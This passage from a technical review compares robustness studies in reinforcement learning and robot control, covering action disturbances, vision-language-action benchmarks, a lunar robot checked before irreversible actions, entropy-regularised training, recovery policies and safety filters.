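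The software can record violations of safety limits, but Glossop states that the experiments did not evaluate these violations. A fifth policy had a safety layer that corrected its actions, but the layer could enforce only one of two limits at a time. This policy performed poorly even without disturbances, so Glossop left it out of the remaining tests.

### Walking robots trained on recorded data

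In *offline* reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and never tries an action itself. Ayabe and colleagues compared three offline methods with three online ones, which learn by interacting with a simulator. In the disturbed tests, they applied the constant torque errors described earlier, up to 30 percent for the Hopper and HalfCheetah robots and 50 percent for Ant. They either drew the errors at random or searched for the most harmful ones. The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes per method.

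| Robot | Training | Clean | Random errors | Worst errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |
| Hopper | offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |

On HalfCheetah, the offline policies had higher returns than the online policies in clean tests and under random errors. Under the worst errors, however, the offline policies lost 94 percent of their clean return, while the online policies lost 42 percent. Choosing policies by their returns in clean and random-error tests alone would therefore have favored the more fragile ones.

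The Hopper results probably reflect falls. Ayabe and colleagues ended an episode when the robot fell, but they reported only returns. A Hopper that stood still for a full episode of 1,000 steps would earn a return of about 1,000, so average returns near 400 suggest that most episodes ended early under both kinds of training.

The recordings in these tests came from a highly trained policy. When Ayabe and colleagues trained the offline policies on recordings from a less skilled one, their return on HalfCheetah without errors fell by about half, to 5,536, but their return under the worst errors rose from 595 to 3,281. A less skilled policy goes through a wider range of states and actions, so the offline policies may have learned from its recordings what to do when a movement goes wrong.

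They also added disturbances to the recorded actions. With random disturbances, the return under the worst errors rose slightly on Hopper and Ant but fell on HalfCheetah, so there was no clear benefit. With the most harmful disturbances, the policies performed badly even when tested without errors, and HalfCheetah's return dropped to 857.

Experience with faulty motors might still be useful. The altered recordings contained the changed actions but not their consequences, so a policy could not learn from them what a weak joint does or how to recover. Recordings from a robot whose joints really were weak would contain that information, but Ayabe and colleagues note that such data are usually impractical to collect.

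### Robot arms that follow instructions

Most vision-language-action models learn by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Training adjusts the model until its actions match those in recorded demonstrations, without using a reward. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models trained by imitation, π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA, on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

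The study tested three models under 17 disturbances to the actions, the camera images, the surroundings or the instructions. π0 was the most robust. The table shows its success under the five action disturbances. Each component of an action runs from −1 to 1.

| Disturbance of the action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 96.0% |
| Random error of up to 0.04 | 63.5% |
| Each component has a 5% chance of jumping to an extreme value | 52.7% |
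| Each component has a 5% chance of a spike of size 1 | 51.7% |
| Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 | 31.4% |
| Constant error of 0.03 | 23.0% |

The constant error did much more harm than random errors of up to 0.04. Errors in the same direction add up, while random ones partly cancel, as in the example of the car beside a drop.

Guo and colleagues conclude that action disturbances harm performance the most. On average, the robot policy π0 completed 44 percent of tasks under action disturbances, 63 percent under image disturbances, 75 percent under changed surroundings and 81 percent under altered instructions. In a separate test with increasing noise, its success rate fell to 52.4 percent at a noise level of 0.05 and to zero at 0.1.

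The most harmful single disturbance, however, affected the images. π0 completed only 20.8 percent of tasks when a tenth of the pixels took extreme values. The averages also depend on how the disturbances are grouped. Guo and colleagues counted a repeated 200-newton push on the robot as a change in the surroundings, and π0 completed 37.1 percent of tasks under it. Without the push, the average for surroundings would be 94 percent instead of 75.

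Guo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, disturbing its motor calibration and interfering with its communication link. π0 completed every task without these disturbances, but with them the gripper often missed the bowl and occasionally knocked it over. They attribute such failures to the training demonstrations, which seldom show how to recover from a wrong movement. If they are right, the main problem is poor recovery rather than a small margin for error.

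In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a different ranking on the same collection of tasks. They tested seven models, including π0.5, a successor to π0. Their descriptions of the models mention several ways of generating actions but no reinforcement learning. They ran each model through 200 clean episodes and 13,200 disturbed ones, covering 22 disturbances at three strengths.

Chen and colleagues divide each model's success under disturbance by its success in the clean test. Averaged over the seven models, this share was 74 percent for changed surroundings, 61 percent for disturbed actions, 56 percent for language, 55 percent for vision and 54 percent for body sensing (the arm's measurements of its own joints and hand). Disturbing actions therefore reduced success less, on average, than disturbing any of the three inputs. For UniVLA, GR00T-N1.7 and CogACT, however, disturbances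 to one of the inputs did slightly less harm than disturbances to actions.

The next table shows how often π0.5 completed its tasks when its actions went wrong.

| Disturbance of the action | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of 1, 3 or 5 steps | 72.5% | 63.5% | 35.0% |
| 5%, 10% or 20% of actions dropped | 73.5% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 | 73.0% | 73.5% | 68.5% |

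Delayed actions were worse than dropped ones for all seven models, which kept 48 percent of their clean success rate under delay and 70 percent when actions were missing. Part of the gap comes from the perturbation strengths chosen, because a delay affects every action, whereas the strongest dropout leaves four out of five intact. The tests also replaced dropped actions with zeros. For a model whose actions are relative movements, such as GR00T-N1.7, a zero makes the arm pause, which is a mild failure when nothing else is moving.

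The order of the losses is more trustworthy than their size. π0.5 completed 97 percent of tasks in the clean test but only about 74 percent under many of the mildest disturbances, including image compression that a person would hardly notice. Its success rate also rose from 75.5 percent with one extra object on the table to 93 percent with five. A loss of about 20 points under almost any disturbance may come from the test setup. Comparing mild with strong disturbances avoids this problem. From mild to strong, π0.5 lost 37.5 points to delay, 4.5 to noise and 1 to dropped actions, so delay remains by far the most harmful.

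### Why the rankings conflict

Comparing disturbances across channels requires a common unit, and no natural one exists. Glossop and colleagues measured action disturbances in newtons and observation errors in metres, radians and their rates of change, but there is no physical basis for equating 5 newtons on the cart with an error of 0.1 radians in the pole's angle. Guo and colleagues instead expressed each disturbance as a percentage of the largest value its channel allows. Equal percentages can still have different effects. An error of 5 percent in every movement can ruin a grasp, while the same percentage error in each pixel's brightness may barely change the picture.

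Even within the action channel, noise levels are hard to compare without knowing the pattern of the noise. Guo and colleagues found that π0 failed every task at a noise level of 0.1, while Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 still completed 68.5 percent at 0.1. The models differ, and the noise may too, but Guo and colleagues do not name the pattern behind their figure. No pattern in their table fits it well. Complete failure at 0.1 is hard to reconcile with 31.4 percent success under Gaussian noise of 0.3 if the noise was random, and a constant error should not have produced higher success at 0.05 than at 0.03. At least one of these figures may use a different scale or contain a misprint, so the collapse at 0.1 is weak evidence about action noise in general.

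The effect of a disturbed action also depends on how soon the policy can respond. The cart policies chose a new force at every step. Chen and colleagues had their models carry out ten actions before planning again, so an error in the second action could go uncorrected for eight more. Action disturbances should therefore disrupt these robot arms more than the cart, even if both policies are equally good at recovering.

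The tests also differ in their tasks and scores. A cart can drift several centimetres and recover, but a gripper that closes a few centimetres from a bowl misses it. Return, the total reward, falls gradually as control gets worse, while task success can drop suddenly once errors exceed the width of the grasp. The average for a channel also depends on which disturbances the tester includes, as with the 200-newton push.

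No ranking of channels therefore applies to robots in general. For a particular robot, it is more useful to compare disturbances at the levels its hardware is likely to produce, such as its measured delay or the calibration error of its motors.

Some robustness tests do not disturb actions. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 disturbances, 12 to the instructions and 16 to the images. Good results on such a test may not carry over to disturbed actions. Guo and colleagues found that an existing add-on that removes distracting details from camera images raised π0's success by an average of 4 points under image disturbances, but gave no measurable improvement under the other kinds of disturbance.

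### The right actions with the wrong scaling table

Tai's experiment used the wrong table of statistics to turn the same stored numbers into different movements. Tai started with 30 demonstrations in each of four groups of LIBERO tasks and kept those that succeeded with the right table. The wrong tables came from related datasets in the same workflow, where they are easy to mix up. The experiment involved no attacker and no running policy, so the results do not depend on any model's training.

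| Task group | Right table | Wrong tables |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 28 of 28 | 2, 5 and 8 of 28 |
| Spatial | 26 of 26 | 0, 3 and 4 of 26 |
| Object | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 with each of four tables |
| Long | 23 of 23 | 0, 0 and 1 of 23 |

An engineer can calculate the error before the robot moves. Suppose the right table maps outputs from 0 to 1 onto movements from l to l + w, and the wrong table maps them onto movements from l′ to l′ + w′. An output z then produces a movement that is wrong by

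(l′ − l) + z · (w′ − w).

In the earlier example with tables of 4 and 8 centimetres, this gives 0 + 0.75 · 4 = 3 centimetres. Tai proposes computing the average error over a set of recorded actions as a check before deployment.

A large average error shows that something is wrong, but it does not predict exactly how many tasks will fail. In the Goal group, a table with an average error of 0.132 left 5 successes, while one with an average error of 0.151 left 8. The effect of an error also depends on its direction and on the local margin of the intended action.

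### Lost tasks and violations

Two of the studies described so far in this section report returns, and the four on robot arms report completed tasks, but none counts violations. Some tests described earlier, such as CORE-RL, count violations separately, but most tests do not.

A success rate, like a return, does not measure how many episodes were dangerous. A robot arm that misses a bowl and stops counts as a failure, and so does one that drives its gripper into the table. An arm that knocks over a glass and then completes its task counts as a success.

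In Guo and colleagues' tests on a real robot, the arm sometimes descended straight towards the table when shadows changed how far away things appeared, a failure they call catastrophic. Their results count each such episode only as a failed task. They did not push the real arm because this could damage it, so they tested the disturbance most likely to cause physical harm only in simulation.

### A lunar robot that checks before irreversible actions

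In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted a planning agent's dangerous actions. They simulated a robot that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a Moon base. A general-purpose language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, plans the work and calls the robot's skills as tools. They gave the model instructions and descriptions of the skills, but did not train it for these missions with reinforcement learning.

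A tool call can fail without an error message. The gripper may close on nothing while its controller reports that the movement is complete. The system therefore ignores such reports and relies on physical evidence. After trying to pick something up, it checks how far the jaws closed, whether the arm rose at least 5 centimetres and how the camera image changed. It then records each intended effect as verified, refuted or unverified.

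Two actions in these missions are irreversible: removing a module from a unit that still has power, which ruins the connector, and handing over cargo, which locks it in place. Huang and colleagues call an irreversible action *hazardous* if one of its preconditions is false, for example if the destination is already occupied. They compared three rules for deciding when the robot may act:

- **Strict:** carry out an action only after verifying all its preconditions.
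- **Optimistic:** carry out any action unless one of its preconditions is known to be false.
- **Asymmetric:** treat reversible actions in nearly the same way, but carry out an irreversible action only after verifying all its preconditions. If they cannot be verified, stop.

The robot took 8 hazardous actions in 36 runs under the optimistic rule and none in 58 runs under the asymmetric rule. Six of the eight occurred in runs where the experimenters had inserted an irreversible action into the plan, so these totals exaggerate how often the language model caused hazardous actions by itself. The 58 runs also include 21 on routine missions that the robot never attempted under the optimistic rule. On the four missions where irreversible actions mattered most, with nothing inserted, the robot took two hazardous actions in 12 runs under the optimistic rule and none in 12 under the asymmetric rule.

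A much larger set of simplified simulations supports the result. These used a search program instead of the language model, and each action had only an 84.7 percent chance of achieving its full effect. With accurate sensors, the strict and asymmetric rules led to no hazardous actions in 21,000 trials each, while the optimistic rule led to hazardous actions in about 7 percent of trials. Huang and colleagues also prove that, if the sensors are accurate, the asymmetric rule prevents hazardous actions whatever the planner proposes.

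The optimistic rule led to a hazardous action in 2,033 trials. In 1,405 of them, the system had never checked the precondition that turned out to be false. In another 616, it had checked the result of an earlier step, but the evidence was inconclusive and the robot went ahead anyway. A wrong inventory entry caused the other 12.

Checking before irreversible actions took extra time but saved some missions. The check itself usually took 5.7 seconds, but the robot first had to get into position. On the nine non-routine missions, the median time was 991 seconds under the asymmetric rule and 801 seconds under the optimistic one. When the cargo's destination was occupied, however, the robot completed 5 of 7 deliveries under the asymmetric rule and 2 of 9 under the optimistic one. After each of the six mistaken handovers, the cargo ended up on the ground, where the robot could not pick it up. Under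 the strict rule, which also requires checks before reversible actions, the median run lasted 1.5 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.1 times under the asymmetric rule.

The same rule could apply to an agent that manages files. Creating a folder is easy to undo, so the agent can just try it. Before deleting an original, it should check that the copy exists rather than assume the earlier copy command worked.

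The protection from the asymmetric rule depends on how accurate the sensors are. In the simplified simulations, no hazardous actions occurred under the rule when at most 2 percent of sensor readings were wrong. The error rate measured on the simulated robot was 0.7 percent. Hazardous actions occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials when 5 percent of readings were wrong, and in 4 of 1,000 when 10 percent were wrong.

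## How training makes a policy keep or lose its margin

Huang and colleagues made their lunar robot safer by adding a rule outside the planner, without retraining. Training determines how close to danger most policies operate, and ordinary training tends to remove any margin that reduces reward.

### Why the best score is often at the edge

In the cliff game, the route one row above the edge scores two points less than the route along the edge. If no action ever fails in training, the agent gains nothing by staying farther from the edge, so an algorithm that finds the highest return will learn the edge route. A bigger penalty for falling does not help, because an agent that follows the edge route without slipping never falls.

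Many methods for safe reinforcement learning give each violation a *cost*, separate from the reward, and search for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, call such a problem *tempting* if some policy that exceeds the limit has a higher return than the best policy within it. They prove that in a tempting problem, the best policy within the limit has an expected cost equal to the limit.

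Suppose violations may occur in at most 5 percent of episodes. A careful policy causes violations in 2 percent of episodes, and a riskier policy that earns more reward causes them in 32 percent. An agent that follows the riskier policy in one episode out of ten and the careful one otherwise has a violation rate of 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 32 = 5 percent. This mixture stays within the limit and earns more than the careful policy alone. The theorem covers policies with an extra on-off variable, which makes such mixtures possible.

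A policy at the limit exceeds it if a disturbance raises the violation rate at all. The limit applies to an average cost and does not constrain the distance from unsafe states, so even a limit of zero permits the edge policy in the ten-step walk, which never falls when its actions work.

The theory also implies that a disturbance can be dangerous because it improves performance. Any policy that earns a higher return than the best permitted policy exceeds the cost limit, so a disturbance that raises the best permitted policy's return must push its cost over the limit. Liu and colleagues use this to design an attack that raises return and is hard to notice because the task seems to be going well. Their attacks falsify observations, but the argument also applies to disturbed actions, because the executed actions still form a policy.

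They also derive a bound on the harm from one false observation, which is proportional to

p + γ / (1 − γ).

Here p is the highest probability, over all actions, of moving directly from the current state to an unsafe one. They conclude that a safe policy should keep a distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but the bound gives it little support. With γ = 0.99, the bound's second term is 99, so reducing p from 1 to 0 lowers the bound by only 1 percent.

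### Learning from exploratory slips

A simple way to make training punish the edge is to let the agent slip while it learns. SARSA and Q-learning, the two algorithms in the textbook cliff experiment, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return after each action. When action a leads to state s′ with reward r, both update the estimate by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · (target − Q(s, a)),

where η is a small step size. They differ only in the target:

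| Algorithm | Target |
|---|---|
| SARSA | r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next |
| Q-learning | r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) |

In the cliff-walking example in Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent chooses a random action 10 percent of the time. A quarter of those random actions are "down", so an agent in the row next to the cliff steps off it on 2.5 percent of its moves there.

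Suppose the agent moves right to another cell beside the cliff, where the estimates are −6 for right, −8 for up, −8 for left and −113 for down. Without discounting, the Q-learning target is −1 − 6 = −7. The SARSA target depends on the next action, and on average it is

−1 + 0.925 · (−6) + 0.025 · (−8 − 8 − 113) = −9.8.

The possible slip therefore lowers SARSA's value estimate for this cell by 2.8 points. The whole detour reduces the return by only two points, and there are ten such cells, so SARSA learns to stay away from the edge. Q-learning learns the route along the edge, and its agent falls more often during training because it still explores there.

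SARSA's margin depends on how much the agent explores. If it chooses randomly with probability ε, the risk of falling from the ten cells beside the cliff lowers the expected return by about 10 · (ε/4) · 100 = 250ε points. The two-point detour is worthwhile only if ε is above about 0.8 percent. If the designer gradually reduces exploration to zero, as is common, SARSA ends up on the edge as well. To keep the margin, the agent has to keep exploring until training ends, and it will sometimes fall as a result. Those falls are harmless in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a real machine.

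### Training against an adversary

Random exploration rarely produces the most harmful sequence of actions. Tessler and colleagues instead trained an adversary together with the agent, using their definitions of replaced and blended actions. Their method uses one neural network for the agent's policy, another for the adversary's, and a third to estimate the return when both act together. Training alternates between several updates of the agent and one of the adversary.

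The first experiments covered many settings on the one-legged Hopper, with five policies trained for each. The policies were then tested without an adversary over 100 episodes, using body masses that had not occurred in training. When the adversary had replaced actions outright during training, the policies did best if it had acted on 10 to 15 percent of steps. When it had blended its actions with the policy's, its strength had no clear relationship to the result.

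The researchers then used the chosen settings on other simulated robots and replaced some actions with random ones. In most tasks, both kinds of adversarial training beat standard training, even when no actions were replaced. A major exception was InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task, where training with replaced actions gave worse results than standard training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for Hopper may not suit the task, or that a strong adversary keeps the agent from learning to balance the pole.

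A further experiment tested whether the agent needs to experience the adversary's actions during training. The algorithm still accounted for the adversary when estimating returns, but it collected data without the adversary's interference. Most of the benefit remained when actions were blended, but when they were replaced, the policy improved only with real interference during training. This is probably because the robot has to practise recovering from the states that replaced actions lead to.

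These results measure return, so they do not show that the policies kept a larger safety margin. Training of this kind also does not reliably improve return, since Nie and colleagues found that it sharply lowered Ant's return.

### Learning violations in order to avoid them

An adversary can also learn to cause violations rather than lower the return. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023), in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one to train a separate safety policy. Their method, AdvEx-RL, has three steps:

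1. Train an adversary that controls the agent and tries to cause as many violations as possible. This also produces an estimate of the danger of each action in each state.
2. Train a safety policy whose choices differ as much as possible from the adversary's and lead to states with a low estimated danger.
3. While the agent is running, let an ordinary task policy choose the actions. If the estimated danger of an action is above a threshold, use the safety policy's action instead.

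The second step needs the danger estimate because a policy can differ from the adversary and still be unsafe. If two actions are fatal and the adversary always chooses the first, a policy that always chooses the second differs from it completely but is just as deadly.

The theory assumes that the adversary is optimal and that every state has at least one action leading to a safe neighbouring state. The second assumption is false for the boat just above the waterfall and for many machines with momentum. In such cases, the threshold has to trigger the safety policy before the agent leaves the viability kernel.

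Rahman and colleagues tested AdvEx-RL mainly on three navigation tasks in which the agent must reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. They replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or with an adversary's, and compared AdvEx-RL with seven other methods. All the methods were safe when no actions were replaced. As the share of replaced actions grew, most methods became much less safe, especially against the adversary, while AdvEx-RL kept a safety score above 75 percent. The researchers call this figure an average in one part of the paper and a minimum in another.

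The score is the share of the maximum episode length that passes before a violation, and an episode without a violation counts as 100 percent. An agent scores 75 percent if it hits a wall three quarters of the way through every episode, or if it hits a wall immediately in a quarter of its episodes and never in the rest. The result suggests that AdvEx-RL delays or prevents violations better than the alternatives, but it does not give a violation rate.

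Soft actor-critic (SAC), one of the seven alternatives, was reasonably safe under disturbance even though it is a standard algorithm with no safety measures. SAC rewards a policy for varying its actions, and the next method uses this reward to create a margin.

### Rewarding varied choices

Massiani and colleagues study policies that maximise

E[sum over t of γᵗ · (r(t) + τ · H(t))].

H(t) is the *entropy* of the policy's choice at step t, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. It is zero if the policy always chooses the same action, and ln k if it chooses among k actions with equal probability. The *temperature* τ sets the weight of entropy relative to reward.

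A policy that is certain to avoid violations can choose only viable actions, so its entropy in state s is at most ln Λ(s), where Λ(s) is the number of viable actions in s. In the ten-step walk, this limit is ln 3 = 1.10 in the edge row and ln 4 = 1.39 in the inner row. The policy can therefore earn up to 0.29 more points per step in the inner row at a temperature of 1, and up to 2.9 more at a temperature of 10.

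The effect spreads to states further from danger. A policy that avoids the edge row will seldom move towards it from the inner row, which lowers the policy's entropy there too and favours staying even further away. It still makes such moves occasionally, because ruling them out would lower its entropy even more. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q includes the value of future entropy. After training, the agent always takes the most likely action.

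A learning program usually does not know which actions are viable, so Massiani and colleagues replace the strict ban on violations with a penalty p. The trained policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. Since this is never zero, the policy always has some chance of choosing a fatal action. If a fatal action and a safe one differ only by the penalty, the odds of choosing the fatal one are exp(−p/τ) to 1. With p = 50, the odds are about 1 to 22,000 at a temperature of 5, but more than 1 to 3 at a temperature of 50. The penalty has to grow in proportion to the temperature to keep the odds the same.

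At high temperatures, even the most likely action can become unsafe. In the cliff experiment, an agent that falls stays in the cliff, where it loses no more points and keeps earning the maximum entropy reward. This reward grows with the temperature while the penalty for falling stays fixed, so at a high enough temperature the agent gets a higher return by falling. If an episode ends at the first violation, the agent loses all its later entropy reward, and this loss acts as an additional penalty that grows with the temperature.

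The penalty must also be larger when the violation comes long after the fatal decision. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty that arrives 50 steps later counts for 8 percent of its size, so it has to be 13 times as large to have the same effect. Extremely large penalties can make neural networks numerically unstable. A warning signal that applies the penalty earlier reduces the size needed.

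In the cliff experiment, Massiani and colleagues computed the best policies for several temperatures. As the temperature rose, the most likely path moved away from the cliff and took longer to reach the goal. When only entropy counted, an agent that started on the left headed for the top-left corner instead of the goal.

They then trained policies with SAC on Pendulum and Hopper, without action noise. They trained 25 policies for each temperature and tested each one in 100 episodes at every noise level. The table shows the share of episodes without a violation when random errors were as large as half or all of the maximum action.

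| Temperature | Pendulum, no noise | Half | Full | Hopper, no noise | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 8% | 100% | 30% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

At half-strength noise, the Pendulum policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 failed in 84 percent of episodes, while those trained at 0.3 almost never failed.

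The Hopper results show the same trend but vary much more between training runs. The robots hopped more slowly at high temperatures, and part of the improvement may come from the robots described earlier that stood still. The highest temperature also gave a worse clean record than temperatures of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8.

Massiani and colleagues prove the limit on entropy, and that a higher temperature never lowers the total entropy of the best safe policy. They also prove that a large enough finite penalty makes the most likely action viable in every viable state. These proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and deterministic outcomes. The three experiments, not the proofs, show that the path moves away from danger and that this helps under action noise. Entropy, like the count of viable actions, is a poor guide to robustness if faults nearly always produce the same harmful action.

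The method is easy to try because SAC and similar algorithms already include the entropy term. However, it lowers the return, and at high temperatures the policy may not do its task at all. Massiani and colleagues also advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature during training if robustness matters. The margin shrinks when the randomness that created it disappears, as it does with SARSA's exploration.

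### Recovery policies

A designer can train a second policy to take over near danger instead of giving one policy a margin. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to reduce falls during training. The designer defines a safe region by the height and tilt of the robot's body. The policy being trained chooses the actions inside this region, and a recovery policy trained in advance tries to bring the robot back upright when it leaves. The region starts small and grows during training.

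Learning from such episodes is difficult because two policies produced them. Standard PPO would treat the recovery policy's actions as if the main policy had chosen them. SafeExplorer leaves the recovery policy's steps out of the main policy update, but still counts their effect on the return. It also trains the main policy to imitate successful recoveries.

The next table shows the average number of falls during training on three simulated robots. Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot.

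| Robot | Standard PPO | SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including falls while training the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column is the fairer comparison for someone who has no recovery policy yet. The benefit grows if one recovery policy can serve several training runs. A poor recovery policy can be worse than none, as on another robot, Walker2D, where inadequate recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as standard PPO.

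SafeExplorer also had fewer falls on Go1 than two methods that limit the expected cost. Daneshmand and colleagues set the limit for those methods at 0.05 falls per episode, but one of them, CPO, ended at 0.96. A constrained method can therefore far exceed its limit even without disturbances.

The main policy may come to rely on the recovery policy during training, because leaning too far no longer leads to a fall. Fewer falls in training therefore do not guarantee that the main policy has a margin of its own. To test this, Daneshmand and colleagues turned the recovery policy off near the end of training. The main policy then fell 0.00 times per episode on HalfCheetah, 0.12 times on Ant and 0.39 times on Go1. On Go1, the recovery policy had still been controlling about 5 percent of steps before it was turned off. The designer has to keep the recovery policy available in use, and a fault that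 disables it removes much of the protection.

In another experiment, they added random noise to every action on HalfCheetah, including the recovery policy's. They trained ten new policies at each noise level. The table gives the averages, with the standard deviation for falls.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Falls during training | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 ± 211 | 4,609 |
| 0.05 | 182 ± 267 | 4,212 |
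| 0.10 | 388 ± 329 | 2,813 |
| 0.20 | 1,659 ± 1,807 | 1,863 |

The difference between the first two rows is far too small to be meaningful, and even the rise to 388 could be due to chance. At 0.20, when the noise was about as large as the recovery policy's actions, both safety and performance were clearly worse. Each policy trained with the noise it faced, so these figures do not show how a policy trained without noise would perform under a new fault.

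The noise-free result of 164 falls is also much higher than the 15 in the main experiment. The main difference is that the safe region could grow larger, so the recovery policy took over later. A repeat of the main experiment gave 33 falls, which suggests that earlier intervention does help. On Ant, however, fixing the region at a quarter of its usual maximum size reduced falls to 4 but also lowered the return from 2,698 to 990.

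### Safety filters and faults after the check

A safety filter checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly where the state is safe. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) describes a filter that makes the smallest change to the chosen action that satisfies

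h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − λ) · h(current state).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the machine may approach danger, and c is a margin for prediction errors.

Suppose h is a robot's distance from a drop in centimetres, λ is 0.5 and the robot is 5 centimetres away. Without a margin, the filter lets it move to 2.5 centimetres from the drop. If the motor then overshoots by 3 centimetres, the robot goes over the edge. With a margin of c = 3, the robot has to aim to be at least 5.5 centimetres away, so the same overshoot leaves it at least 2.5 centimetres from the drop.

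The designer must set c in advance, because the filter can measure the overshoot only after the action has taken effect. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) analyses actuators that add a bounded error to the filter's output. A stronger condition on the filter can keep the system safe for errors up to a given size, and a suitable condition also limits how far the system can leave the safe region if the error is larger.

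A margin for small errors does not cover an action that fails completely. In the ten-step walk, a filter that blocks only moves over the drop would never change the edge policy's choices, because that policy always moves right. The agent would still fall in 22.4 percent of episodes when 2.5 percent of actions fail. A stricter filter would permit an action only if it leads to a state from which the agent can survive one failure. In the edge row, this filter would replace "right" with "up", then let the agent walk along the inner row. Starting from the edge row, the agent would fall in about 3 percent of episodes, mostly because its first action failed. It would need one extra step, plus any needed to return to the inner row after later failures.

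A filter can also make a machine more sensitive to faults. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) describes a simulated flight controller that exceeded its limit on pitch rate, the speed at which an aircraft's nose moves up or down. A standard filter kept every run within the limit, but while it was active, the controller's phase margin and gain margin were close to zero. These margins measure how much extra delay and how much scaling of its response a control system can tolerate before it becomes unstable. A small delay or a wrongly scaled action could therefore destabilise the aircraft. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) notes that most research on the robustness of such filters focuses on whether the system stays within its safety limits, not on how much stability it loses.

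Filters for tasks with discrete states are often called *shields*. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that keeps the probability of a violation below a limit even if the transition probabilities are uncertain. The method samples each action many times in a simulator and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of each possible result. The shield starts with a budget equal to the permitted violation probability. At each step, it allows only choices that stay within the remaining budget under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

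Suppose an action has led to no falls in 100 samples and the remaining budget is 1 percent. A shield that uses the observed rate of zero would allow the action. The robust shield uses the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval, which is about 3.6 percent, so it would block the action. After 1,000 samples without a fall, the upper end would be about 0.4 percent, and the robust shield could allow it. The real method needs wider intervals because it divides the permitted chance of error among all the transitions.

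In experiments on three tasks, including a version of the game *Pacman*, shields based on observed rates often missed the required safety level when there were few samples. The robust shields met it but gave lower returns, and with very few samples the researchers sometimes could not build one. The researchers measured safety with only 15 episodes per training run and three runs per setting, so the proof is much stronger evidence for the robust shield than the measured safety rates are.

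Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not discuss failed actions, but their shield could account for them if actions fail in the simulator as they do in use. Such failures would then be part of the transition probabilities, as the first section showed, and the shield would limit the risk from faults that occur after its check. If every action works in the simulator, the shield covers such faults only because its confidence intervals happen to be wide. Collecting more fault-free data would narrow those intervals and reduce this protection.
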